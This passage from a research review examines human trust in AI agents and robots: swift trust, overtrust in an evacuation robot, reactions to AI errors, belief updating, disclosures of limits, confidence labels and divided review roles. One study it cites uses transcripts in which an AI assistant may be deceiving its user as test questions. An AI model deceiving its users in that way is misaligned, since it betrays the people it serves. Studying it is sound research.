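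Both results suggest that a description of expertise can affect trust, but they conflict on whether a machine starts with an advantage. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, also describe past findings as contradictory on whether people expect automation to be nearly perfect. Any estimate of how much the title "senior procurement analyst" affects trust in an agent today would be a guess.

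How advice is written may matter more than how it is labeled. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared advice with correct labels, false labels and no labels. Correct labels didn't significantly change the gap between expert-style and AI-style advice on any of ten ratings, and false labels changed it on only one. The study measured people's opinions of the advice, not their decisions to follow it. Still, the results are consistent with the warm chatbot's effect on agreement and with the finding that a conversation persuades people far more than a one-line hint.

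### How much a label misleads

A label alone probably misleads most people very little. It can change what they believe about an AI system, and sometimes how much they say they trust it, but the experiments found little change in how often they followed its answers. The best evidence that a label reduces careful checking comes from a small number of managers who were used to seeing AI agents on organization charts. A warm tone seems more likely than a label to make people accept wrong answers, and apparently can do so even when they check as much as before.

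The hospital should therefore worry less about the words "senior procurement analyst" than about who feels responsible for the comparison. Putting its agents on the organization chart might make the title matter. The hospital could test the title's effect by giving officers the same flawed comparisons under two titles. But to detect a fall from 50% to 43% in the share of errors caught, it would need roughly 800 planted errors under each title, even if all its officers were equally careful. It would be much easier to leave the title off and put the responsible officer's name at the top of the comparison.

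## Early failures: search robots, an evacuation robot and mistakes by generative AI

An officer who starts with a good opinion of agents will eventually see one make a mistake. She may then think less of it, use its work less, or both. In two robotics experiments, people had only just met a machine when it failed. Trust fell in one experiment, but in the other everyone still followed the machine's instructions.

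### Three minutes without an answer

Milivojevic and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of swift trust in a team of people and machines, a search of a mock fire scene in Bristol. In December 2023 they recruited 20 members of the public in a former department store, along with a police officer and a firefighter. They asked each participant to imagine being a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire, with the help of a red robot and a blue one.

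Participants carried a tablet around a space of about 200 square meters and scanned ten QR codes, which stood for gas pipework. Five of the codes indicated a safe valve and earned one point each. The other five indicated a damaged pipe. For each of those, the participant had to call a robot and wait while it pointed its camera at a second code near the floor for ten seconds, which earned five points. Between calls, the robots moved around the edge of the room on their own.

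Two experimenters were secretly driving the robots by remote control, which researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" design, and no participant voiced any suspicion afterwards. This setup let the experimenters decide exactly when the robots would fail. For half of the participants, the robots answered every call, while for the other half they stopped answering after three minutes. The tablet then showed "Possible communications problem", and every call produced the reply "Robot is unavailable" while the robots continued their rounds. Three minutes later, participants received a message that communications were back, and the robots came when called again.

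Before and after the search, participants filled in a 14-item questionnaire about their trust in the robots. They also rated whether the robots had integrity and acted as part of the team. Everyone had called a robot once beforehand in a supervised demonstration, so even the first ratings were based on a little evidence.

After the search, people who had experienced the outage trusted the robots significantly less than those who hadn't, and their ratings of the robots' integrity and teamwork had dropped more. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 11 people and the main test treated the before and after ratings as if they came from different people. But the direction fits the 1996 chapter's prediction that swift trust would survive small disappointments but not large ones. Three minutes of silence was a large disappointment, since participants without an outage needed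 only about six minutes for the whole search.

The tablets also recorded what people did.

| Average per participant | Robots always answered | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the blue robot | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages to the red robot | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Inspections done with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Scans done alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

People trusted the robots less but kept using them, and the number of inspections done with a robot hardly changed. They had little choice, because nobody could inspect a damaged pipe alone, and those pipes were worth 25 of the 30 points. The extra messages are also hard to interpret. The researchers planned to treat frequent messages as a sign that people found the robots unpredictable, but anyone whose call fails is likely to press the button again.

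Most people's first reaction to the outage was to call the other robot. This didn't help, because the same fault had cut off both.

Interviewees gave very different explanations for the robots' failure to respond. Some assumed a signal fault, or thought the robots had something more important to do. Others found them "rude" or "selfish", partly because of the curt wording of "Robot is unavailable". One participant first blamed the connection, but started to wonder about the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. All of them had seen a message about a possible communications problem, so a vague warning evidently doesn't stop people from mistaking a technical fault for a character flaw. An agent that fails to open a supplier's file would probably do better to report that than to say only that it can't complete the request.

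Most of those interviewed thought a robot could repair trust by communicating properly or explaining what had happened. For some, it was enough that the robots worked again. One person would return only to "half trust", because the robots might cut out again at any time. These remarks are the only evidence about repair. The researchers measured trust only twice, so they could not tell how far it fell during the outage or how much of it returned before the end. A short-lived agent may not have time to regain any trust.

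### A guide robot in the smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) expected people to abandon a robot that had failed them. The 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly colored robot to a conference room. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It took some volunteers straight to the room, but with others it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice.

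The volunteers then closed the door and read a magazine article, while artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing with white arms toward an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left the way they came in, through a doorway marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it make mistakes a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tested worse failures with a few more volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped moving, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, during the emergency, it pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way, and most people still didn't leave by the route they knew.

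*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who hadn't. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 14 of the 16 people in the extra tests. Those who "stood by" the robot waited next to it in the smoke, which isn't the same as following it but suggests they hadn't dismissed it entirely. The groups were small, and even a result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about one in five.

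The result was surprising because the same group's online experiments had found the opposite. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way out of a virtual maze twice and asked them before each round whether they wanted a robot to guide them. When the robot did badly in the first round, the share of people who said they trusted it dropped by 53%. Reported trust also correlated closely with the decision to use the robot (0.745).

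The stakes mattered even in the maze. Wagner and colleagues report that when the maze was an emergency that people's characters might not survive, one failure halved the share of people who chose to follow the robot. The share fell by 30% when people stood to lose only part of a one-dollar bonus. Some of those playing for the bonus kept using a robot they no longer trusted, because they thought it was better than having no guide.

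### Why the smoke made a difference

Most of the volunteers in the hallway had noticed the robot's mistake, but they may not have thought that a detour on the way to a meeting had any bearing on an evacuation. They may also not have felt in danger, and several explained the smoke away as part of the experiment. But people followed the robot whether or not they found the situation realistic. Another explanation, from Georgia Tech, is that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure.

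Wagner and colleagues suggest another explanation, which seems more convincing than any of these. Many volunteers never noticed the exit sign and looked almost only at the robot, and earlier research had found that people in emergencies become passive and accept directions. These volunteers may have seen only one way out and so never decided whether to trust the robot. This would also explain why the maze results were different. The maze players, unlike the volunteers in the smoke, had to say whether they wanted the robot, which reminded them that they could do without it.

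Afterwards, 81% of the volunteers agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect the volunteers inferred this trust from what they had just done. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they thought of the robot when they opened the door.

The Bristol and Georgia Tech results conflict less than they seem to. Questionnaire ratings fell in Bristol, while the main Georgia Tech result was about behavior, and people in both studies largely kept using the robots. The failures also differed. The Bristol participants had three minutes to get annoyed with a robot that didn't answer. It gave them nothing to follow, and the outage blocked something they needed at that moment. The Georgia Tech guide robot had made its mistake earlier, and it gave a clear instruction to people who had just walked into smoke. Georgia Tech reports that volunteers questioned the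 robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

People sometimes comply with a robot despite their doubts, even when no alarm is sounding. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot asked people outside a locked student dormitory to let it in. Fifteen of them thought it might be carrying a bomb, and thirteen of those let it in.

The robots in these early experiments were simple machines operated by people out of sight. They were also physically present, which a purchasing agent isn't. Still, the officer's situation at 11:40 has something in common with the hallway. She has a deadline and one prominent recommendation, and nothing on the screen reminds her that she could reject it.

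### Paying to use a tool that makes mistakes

A generative AI system may do a hard task well and then get an easy one wrong, which few people would do. Researchers call this pattern a "jagged frontier". If a human accountant couldn't add up a short column of figures, most clients would leave at once. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people hold easy mistakes against an AI tool in the same way.

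In one study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or loop. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong, and its errors fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants earned ten cents for each correct prediction of whether the tool would succeed, which gave them a reason to pay attention. At the end, they saw a summary of the tool's record.

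They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. A successful diagram would earn them 50 cents. For each task, the software drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and wrote instructions for the tool. Because people pay the price drawn and not their own bid, they do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, and who cares only about the money, should bid 30 cents.

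| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

People who saw more errors bid less, as the researchers had expected. The bids look low, but participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted that they could do it well, or disliked the risk. The small variation in the bids is more striking. Between the best record and the worst, the success rate fell by 40 points, but the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only 12. Participants may have reasonably weighed what they saw together with their earlier experience of AI tools.

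Errors on easy diagrams didn't clearly reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.16). A modest effect is still possible, though. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be as large as three cents, which is about how much two additional errors lowered the bid.

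Easy errors may have changed people's opinions more than their bids. Anthis and colleagues also asked people before and after the tasks how useful they expected AI to be for them, and the change in ratings was less favorable after easy errors than after hard ones. But this difference is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.036), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. In an unplanned analysis, easy errors did lower the bids of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Among participants who had seen five easy errors, this group bid about nine cents less than the others. Perhaps the others already knew that AI systems sometimes fail at simple things.

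If so, they were right not to draw the conclusion they would have drawn about an accountant. A spelling mistake in a supplier's name suggests that a human analyst was careless, and a careless analyst probably made other mistakes. The same mistake by an agent may have little to do with how well it read the prices. The officer would need to know which of an agent's mistakes tend to occur together, and she can't learn that from her experience with people.

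### Beliefs that carry over and beliefs that don't move

The diagram experiment measured reliance once, at the end, while *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked it question by question. In that study, 240 people worked with one AI assistant on three kinds of task, with ten questions of each kind. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, and then saw the correct answer. Jones and colleagues found that without this kind of feedback, people couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one. After seeing the answer, participants estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

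People who ended one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy 10 points higher than others' began the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this could reflect that certain people are more optimistic about AI, but the order of the tasks was random, and the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting estimates, so the experience itself carried over. On this pattern, if one officer concluded from checking invoices that agents are right 95% of the time and another concluded 65%, they would start about 9 to 12 points apart when they both moved on to comparing bids.

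Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Participants used the same assistant for all three tasks, and a system that does well on one kind of work is often better than average on others. Carrying over a third of an impression may be sensible if the tasks are similar, but it is a mistake when they have as little in common as these did. Because the assistant never changed, the experiment also can't show whether people carry their impressions from one short-lived agent to the next.

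Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have. The standard of comparison is a general version of Laplace's rule of succession, which can start from any initial belief:

belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f).

Here p is the initial belief, c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since, and S is the number of earlier observations the initial belief counts as. The researchers estimated S, where they could, by asking participants beforehand what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. So the finding is partly that people reacted less than they had said they would.

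In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers reanalyzed these data and found that "half as much" describes hardly anyone's typical reaction. It is an average of many reports that didn't change and a smaller number that changed by about the right amount. After 67% of the answers, participants reported exactly the same belief as before. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the formula recommends. This second figure somewhat overstates how well they updated, because it leaves out every case in which they should have changed their belief and didn't.

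People can learn from an AI's answer without changing the estimate they report. If someone's initial belief is 80% and is worth ten observations, then under the formula one right answer should raise it to 82% and one wrong answer should lower it to 73%. Someone who thinks in round numbers would still report 80% after the right answer, which is only two points off. Consistent with this, people were less likely to change their estimate after the AI was right. They were also less likely to change it when it was already high.

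Rounding can't be the whole explanation, however. Some participants never changed their estimate during a task, and a few didn't do so in any of their 30 trials. The estimates of those few were off by about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task. Everyone else also started about 30 points off but got to within 21. The feedback contradicted both groups' beliefs by the same amount on average, so the people who never changed their estimates also had something to learn from it.

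People here who thought more highly of the AI let it answer more often, and those who felt sure of themselves let it answer less. In Bristol, trust fell but the number of joint inspections hardly fell. A hospital would need different remedies for these two problems. If an officer's opinion of an agent never changes, a running tally of the agent's results might help. An officer who has already lost faith in the agent but keeps signing its comparisons needs time to check the work, or some other way to get it done, rather than more evidence.

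### What a single result is worth

It can help to change beliefs slowly when the only evidence is one early success or failure. Suppose some of the hospital's agent setups get 90% of their comparisons right and the others get 60%. An officer tries each setup once, keeps it if the comparison is right and drops it if the comparison is wrong. On average, she will drop 10% of the good setups and keep 60% of the poor ones.

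She would do better to combine the result with what she already knew. If nine in ten setups are good, she should expect a comparison to be right 87% of the time before she has seen any results. One success raises the probability that she has a good setup from 90% to 93%, and the chance that the next comparison is right to 88%. One failure lowers them to 69% and 81%. A failure changes her estimates more than a success does because good setups seldom fail. Even after a failure, a good setup is more than twice as likely as a poor one, and 81% may well be better than she could manage alone in the time she has.

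With 20 comparisons, she could be much more confident. If she kept only the setups that got at least 16 right, she would drop about 4% of the good ones and keep about 5% of the poor ones.

This calculation treats every failure as a random draw, which is reasonable only if she doesn't know the cause. If she finds that the agent misread a price because the page was a poor scan, the next agent with the same setup will probably make the same mistake on another poor scan, but she has learned very little about how it would handle typed documents. If the agent failed because the hospital's file server was down, she has learned almost nothing about how well it reads bids. A note of what went wrong will be more useful to her colleagues than a general warning that the agents make mistakes.

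## Telling people about an agent's limits before they start

An officer who finds out that an agent misreads poor scans can leave a note for whoever uses the same setup next. Such a note is an early disclosure, which is information about an agent's abilities, limits or record that people get before or at the start of the work. People working with a short-lived agent may have no other way to learn these things in time. But the note won't help the next officer catch errors if it only changes how she feels about the agent. She has to recognize the cases it applies to and treat them differently.

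### Skin lesions and altered photographs

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when laypeople learn about a model's weaknesses before using it. In October 2025, they asked 418 people in the UK to judge a system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions.

Everyone first learned how to recognize a suspicious mole, how to read the system's screen and how accurate the system was overall. The next part of the introduction depended on the group:

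- One group saw no examples of the system's predictions.
- Three groups saw two examples each, in which the system was confident both times, unconfident both times, or confident once.
- The last group saw one confident and one unconfident example, and also a demonstration of the model's limits. Rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the output a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

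Participants then went through 15 cases. Each screen showed the photograph, a melanoma score, a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the score, and a "reliability score" for how familiar the image was to the model. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Those who estimated the accuracy best earned a small bonus.

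The people who had learned about the limits trusted the predictions more than those who had seen no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67. The other three groups averaged 70 or 71. Differences between the groups on a general questionnaire about trust in the system disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as participants' general tendency to trust AI.

The group that learned about the system's limits had also seen two examples, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples without the demonstration. The two groups differed by only two points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). This result therefore doesn't show that candor makes people see a system as more trustworthy, although a modest message did raise ratings of a partner's integrity in the puzzle game described earlier.

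Participants rated the model's predictions but never chose whether to follow one, so the experiment didn't measure reliance and can't show whether the disclosure improved anyone's decisions. The paper also doesn't report separate results for right and wrong predictions, and an overall average can't show whether participants rated the right ones higher. If the model is right in 10 of 15 cases, someone who rates every prediction 67 has almost the same average as someone who gives 100 to each right prediction and 0 to each wrong one.

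Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust ratings with several measures of the model's actual performance. The set of 15 cases that a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. They take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but it could equally be a sign that people didn't notice. The gap would have depended entirely on the set if everyone had given the same rating whatever they saw, whereas if trust had matched performance perfectly, there would have been no gap for the set to explain. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed some of the difference in performance between sets, but not much.

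Their trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, since the researchers didn't tell them the correct diagnoses, and Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback often can't tell a good adviser from a bad one.

### Four things a disclosure can contain

The purchasing officer could receive several kinds of information before she opens a comparison of bids, and she could do different things with each.

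| Kind of disclosure | Example | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "This agent can make mistakes." | Be more careful with everything |
| Overall accuracy | "Right on 80% of past tenders." | Decide whether to accept its work by default |
| Kinds of failure | "Often misreads prices in scanned tables." | Check the lines that come from scans |
| The agent's own confidence | "I am unsure about the second bid." | Check that bid first |

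### General warnings

A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't show people which ones to doubt. At best, it prompts them to check the answers, which is how they find the bad ones. If they become warier without checking, they will reject right answers along with wrong ones, which does more harm than good when the agent is usually right.

Warnings often don't change behavior. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After a student picked one diagnosis, they showed the student feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

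The trial was small enough to have missed a substantial effect. A rough calculation from its confidence interval puts the true rate with a warning anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The students also relied on the advice so little that a warning could hardly have reduced their reliance. Low reliance can't explain the results of Jones and colleagues, whose participants relied heavily on an adviser despite a warning, though those experiments had no unwarned group.

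The most encouraging result comes from an experiment that measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. For some participants, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

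| Logic questions where the advice differed from the first answer | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 44% | 56% |

The reminder seems to have made people better at choosing which advice to follow, not just warier. The ratio of how often they followed right advice to how often they followed wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant improvement in that ratio among 12 comparisons, so it may well be due to chance. The reminder also didn't significantly raise the number of correct answers.

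With the jars, the reminder made people move less toward the advice but didn't help them choose better, possibly because they could check a logical argument by rereading it but had no good way to check a count of beans they couldn't see. Bo and colleagues suggest that the longer, more detailed advice about the jars may have mattered too. They also expect people to stop noticing a fixed reminder over time, and this will probably happen to an officer who sees the same sentence under forty comparisons a week.

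In their review of this research, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. They distinguish between being skeptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. An officer may doubt a figure without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Most experiments measure only whether people relied on the answer, so they can't show at which step a warning failed.

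### One figure for overall accuracy

Suppose the officer reads that an agent is right 76% of the time. If she would be right only 37% of the time on her own and can't tell the agent's right answers from its wrong ones, she should follow it every time.

People don't seem to treat such a figure this way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they would have got the same score by following it on a random third of the questions and keeping their own answers on the rest. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't help, as accuracy with them was 48.8%.

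Without a comparison group that never saw the figure, this doesn't test the effect of the figure itself. People might have followed the AI even less without it. The sample was also tiny, as the reported test statistics imply about 27 participants.

Few recent experiments seem to compare people who are shown an accuracy figure with people who are not. According to Chen and colleagues, older experiments, mostly with simpler prediction systems, found that information about accuracy could increase reliance. Ventura and colleagues add that in earlier studies, the accuracy people observed often mattered more than the accuracy they had read about. An officer who has never used an agent has not observed its accuracy, so a stated figure might influence her more than it influenced those participants, but nobody appears to have tested this with short-lived agents.

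### The kinds of case in which the agent fails

Telling people where an agent is likely to fail can help them catch many more errors in the same checking time. Suppose a comparison has 40 figures, 8 of them from scanned tables. The agent misreads 30% of scanned figures and 2% of the others, so there are about three errors on average. If the officer has time to check eight figures and picks them at random, she will find 0.6 errors on average. If she has been warned about scanned tables and checks those eight figures instead, she will find 2.4 on average.

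Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of information promising. Their main evidence is a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. In three domains, descriptions of how an AI system behaved, including where it tended to fail, helped people spot its errors and rely on it more appropriately. This is only one study, and it predates most work with AI agents, but it does test whether people can tell when the AI is wrong, which is the right thing to measure.

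Participants in the skin-lesion experiment were also told about a weakness, but this had little effect. One likely reason is that they couldn't tell which cases the weakness affected. They knew that a different angle or different lighting might have changed the output, but they saw only one photograph of each lesion and couldn't find out what another would have produced. A warning about badly blurred photographs would have been easier to use, provided that the model did worse on them.

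Some agents may not fail in a way that anyone can describe in advance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a score for what they call outcome consistency. They run an agent several times on the same task and calculate the share of runs, p, in which it succeeds. The task's score is

(2p − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Take two agents that are both right 80% of the time. One always succeeds on the same 80% of invoices and always fails on the rest, so its score is 1. The other has an 80% chance of success on every invoice, so its score is 0.36. Somebody could study the first agent's failures and perhaps find that they are all scans. The second agent's failures have no pattern to find, and a second run would often give a different answer.

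Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from May 2026, and ran each task five times. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A few failures in a single run may therefore look like a pattern when there isn't one, so a hospital should run its test invoices more than once before it tells officers that an agent fails on one kind of invoice.

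### The agent's own confidence

Unlike a general warning or an overall figure, a statement of confidence can vary from answer to answer. But the agent can usually give it only after doing the work. Before they start, people can learn how to treat such statements, which depends on whether the agent tends to be right when it is confident.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people each answered 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle alone, they saw a simulated AI's answer, labeled with high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence label matched its correctness on eight puzzles (right with high confidence, or wrong with low confidence), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

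Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label matched and by 2 points when it was reversed. People tended to accept wrong answers that came with high confidence and reject right ones that came with low confidence. Each condition used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap, but the pattern of errors is consistent with people following the labels.

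Over the whole session, leaving out the medium ones, those labels pointed the right way on 8 of 15 puzzles, about as often as chance. Participants followed them without knowing this. An officer meeting an agent for the first time also can't tell whether its "I am unsure" means anything.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two properties that an agent's confidence needs. It is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if the agent is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

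When agents rated their own confidence after finishing each task, recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, had generally improved on simulated customer-service work, where an agent changes bookings or issues refunds. It had not generally improved on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So an agent's average confidence may be about right even when its confidence on a particular task is a poor guide to whether it succeeded.

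For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues suggest, as a question for research, that reliability measured by outsiders might inform people better than an agent's statements about itself. Their experiments measured only agents, so it remains to be tested whether users make better decisions when they see measured reliability than when they see the agent's own confidence. Users could also see both. For example, a hospital could count how often its agent had been right when it said it was sure, and print that number next to the word "sure".

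### A track record for an agent with no past

A newly started agent has no track record of its own, but test results for the same model, with the same instructions and tools, on similar tasks can serve as one. Those results become less informative if the model, instructions, tools or type of task changes.

| What changes | Example | Why the record becomes weaker |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider releases an update | The new version may fail on different cases, even if its average accuracy is the same |
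| The instructions | Someone rewrites the prompt to make it shorter | Some models do noticeably worse when the same request is worded differently |
| The tools | The supplier database renames its fields | The agent may look in the wrong place or misread a date |
| The tasks | A new supplier sends scans | The old average came from an easier mix of documents |

Rabanser and colleagues provide some evidence on how much these changes matter. They reworded each task in five ways that kept the meaning the same, and models differed substantially in how well they coped. Most models coped well with renamed fields, new date formats and simulated tool failures, although the tests covered only some of the changes that happen in practice. Rewording a request can therefore do more damage than a tool failure, so a hospital should record even minor edits to the prompt. The researchers used only one scaffold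 (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each set of tasks, so they can't say how far an agent's record still applies after the scaffold changes.

An agent's accuracy record can become misleading when its tasks change, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent gets 98% of typed invoices right and 70% of scanned ones. If one invoice in ten is a scan, its record will be about 95%. If a new supplier raises the share of scans to half, its accuracy will fall to 84%, but its record will still show 95% until somebody tests it again. Separate figures for typed and scanned invoices would still be correct.

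After a change to an agent, its old results should count for less, but usually not for nothing. Suppose a hospital's agent got 95% of 500 invoices right, somebody then rewrote its instructions, and it has since got 16 of 20 new test invoices right. Pooling all 520 results gives 94%, which almost completely hides the possible decline. If the hospital counts the old record as only 20 results, the estimate is 87.5%. The number 20 is a judgment about how much the new instructions matter, and someone else might reasonably choose 100. The hospital can avoid most of this guesswork by running the new setup on the same 500 invoices.

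### A disclosure for an invoice checker

Here is what a short disclosure could look like for a fictional agent that compares invoices with purchase orders. **The agent and all the figures are invented.**

1. **Job:** Checks that prices and quantities on an invoice match the purchase order. It does not check bank details.
2. **Record:** In a test on 400 old invoices, it flagged 88 of the 100 that had an error and 12 of the 300 that did not.
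3. **Where it fails:** It caught 77 of 80 errors on typed invoices but only 11 of 20 on scanned ones. Check the prices on scans yourself.
4. **Confidence:** When it said "sure", it was right on 330 of 340 invoices. When it said "unsure", it was right on 46 of 60.
5. **What the record covers:** Model, instructions and tools as tested on November 2. The invoice database changed on November 20, and nobody has repeated the test.

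The third line has the best support, because it gives people cases they can recognize and instructions for handling them. On these figures, the agent is 12 times as likely to miss an error on a scan as one on a typed invoice. The test contained only 20 errors on scans, so the true detection rate for scans could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%, but even 77% is well below the 96% for typed invoices. Most of the direct evidence that people use such information well still comes from the 2023 study.

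The evidence partly supports the fourth line. Fregosi and colleagues showed that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are accurate, which is a good reason to publish how accurate the labels have been. Rabanser and colleagues leave open whether officers would then give "unsure" the right weight.

The evidence for the second line is weaker. That line gives two figures because the overall accuracy, 94%, would be easy to misread. If only 2% of real invoices contain an error, about 1 in 400 of the invoices the agent passes will contain one, and about 7 in 10 of its flags will be false alarms. An officer who expected 94% of the flags to be right would soon decide that the agent was broken.

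None of the disclosure experiments tested a line like the first or the last. Kroeger and colleagues surveyed project managers and found that clear roles went together with trust, but that doesn't show that a job description helps people catch errors. The last line is based on how agents behave when their setup changes. An officer may not know what to do with it, so it might be better to have someone repeat the test before the agent checks another invoice.

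There is no line saying that the agent can make mistakes. It would take up space, and the other lines already make that clear.

The hospital could test the disclosure by giving it to half of the officers, adding scanned invoices with known errors to everyone's queue, and counting how many of those each group approves. The test should also include correct scans, to find out whether officers with the disclosure have started rejecting those as well. This would be better than asking officers whether they find the disclosure reassuring, because a tidy list of limits might persuade them that someone has the agent under control. In the skin-lesion experiment, the people who had learned about the model's weaknesses gave it the highest ratings.

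## Dividing the work: who proposes, who checks and who answers for the result

An officer who knows that an agent misreads scans still has to find time to check them, and she may assume that the reviewer agent has already done so. A role structure is meant to prevent such misunderstandings by dividing a task into positions, with rules on who proposes, who checks and who answers for the result. In the emergency department pods, the people in each position had years of training and a license. With agents, someone has to design the positions from scratch, and researchers have begun to compare designs.

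### Two candidate answers or a set of smaller questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions that the model GPT-5-mini had answered with little confidence. Some were about long stories or graduate-level science, some required looking up several facts, and some involved transcripts in which an AI assistant might have been deceiving its user. The participants were laypeople with some experience of evaluating AI output, and they could search the web.

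One group answered alone. Another saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own. For a third group, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them all and gave each answer a confidence score. People had to answer only the sub-questions that scored below 80%, about one in five. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

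| Share of final answers that were right | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People who saw two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People who answered sub-questions | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two candidates raised accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and by 5 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues take this difference as a sign of overreliance, and people did adopt one of the model's candidates in 61% of the cases where it was wrong. But they were no less accurate on average than people working alone, partly because the second candidate was sometimes right when the model's main answer wasn't.

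Seeing the candidates did harm on some questions, which the average doesn't show. In the larger set of 191 questions from which these 122 came, most people answered 15 correctly alone but incorrectly after seeing two wrong candidates. Many of these questions were tedious, and people seem to have used the candidates as a shortcut. On another 24 questions, a right candidate helped the majority get the right answer.

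### Did the sub-questions improve people's judgment?

The table shows little evidence of this. People who answered sub-questions lost the benefit of seeing the model's answer when it was right, and did about as well as people working alone when it was wrong. Since the model's candidate answers had caused no measurable harm on average, the sub-questions mostly took away help.

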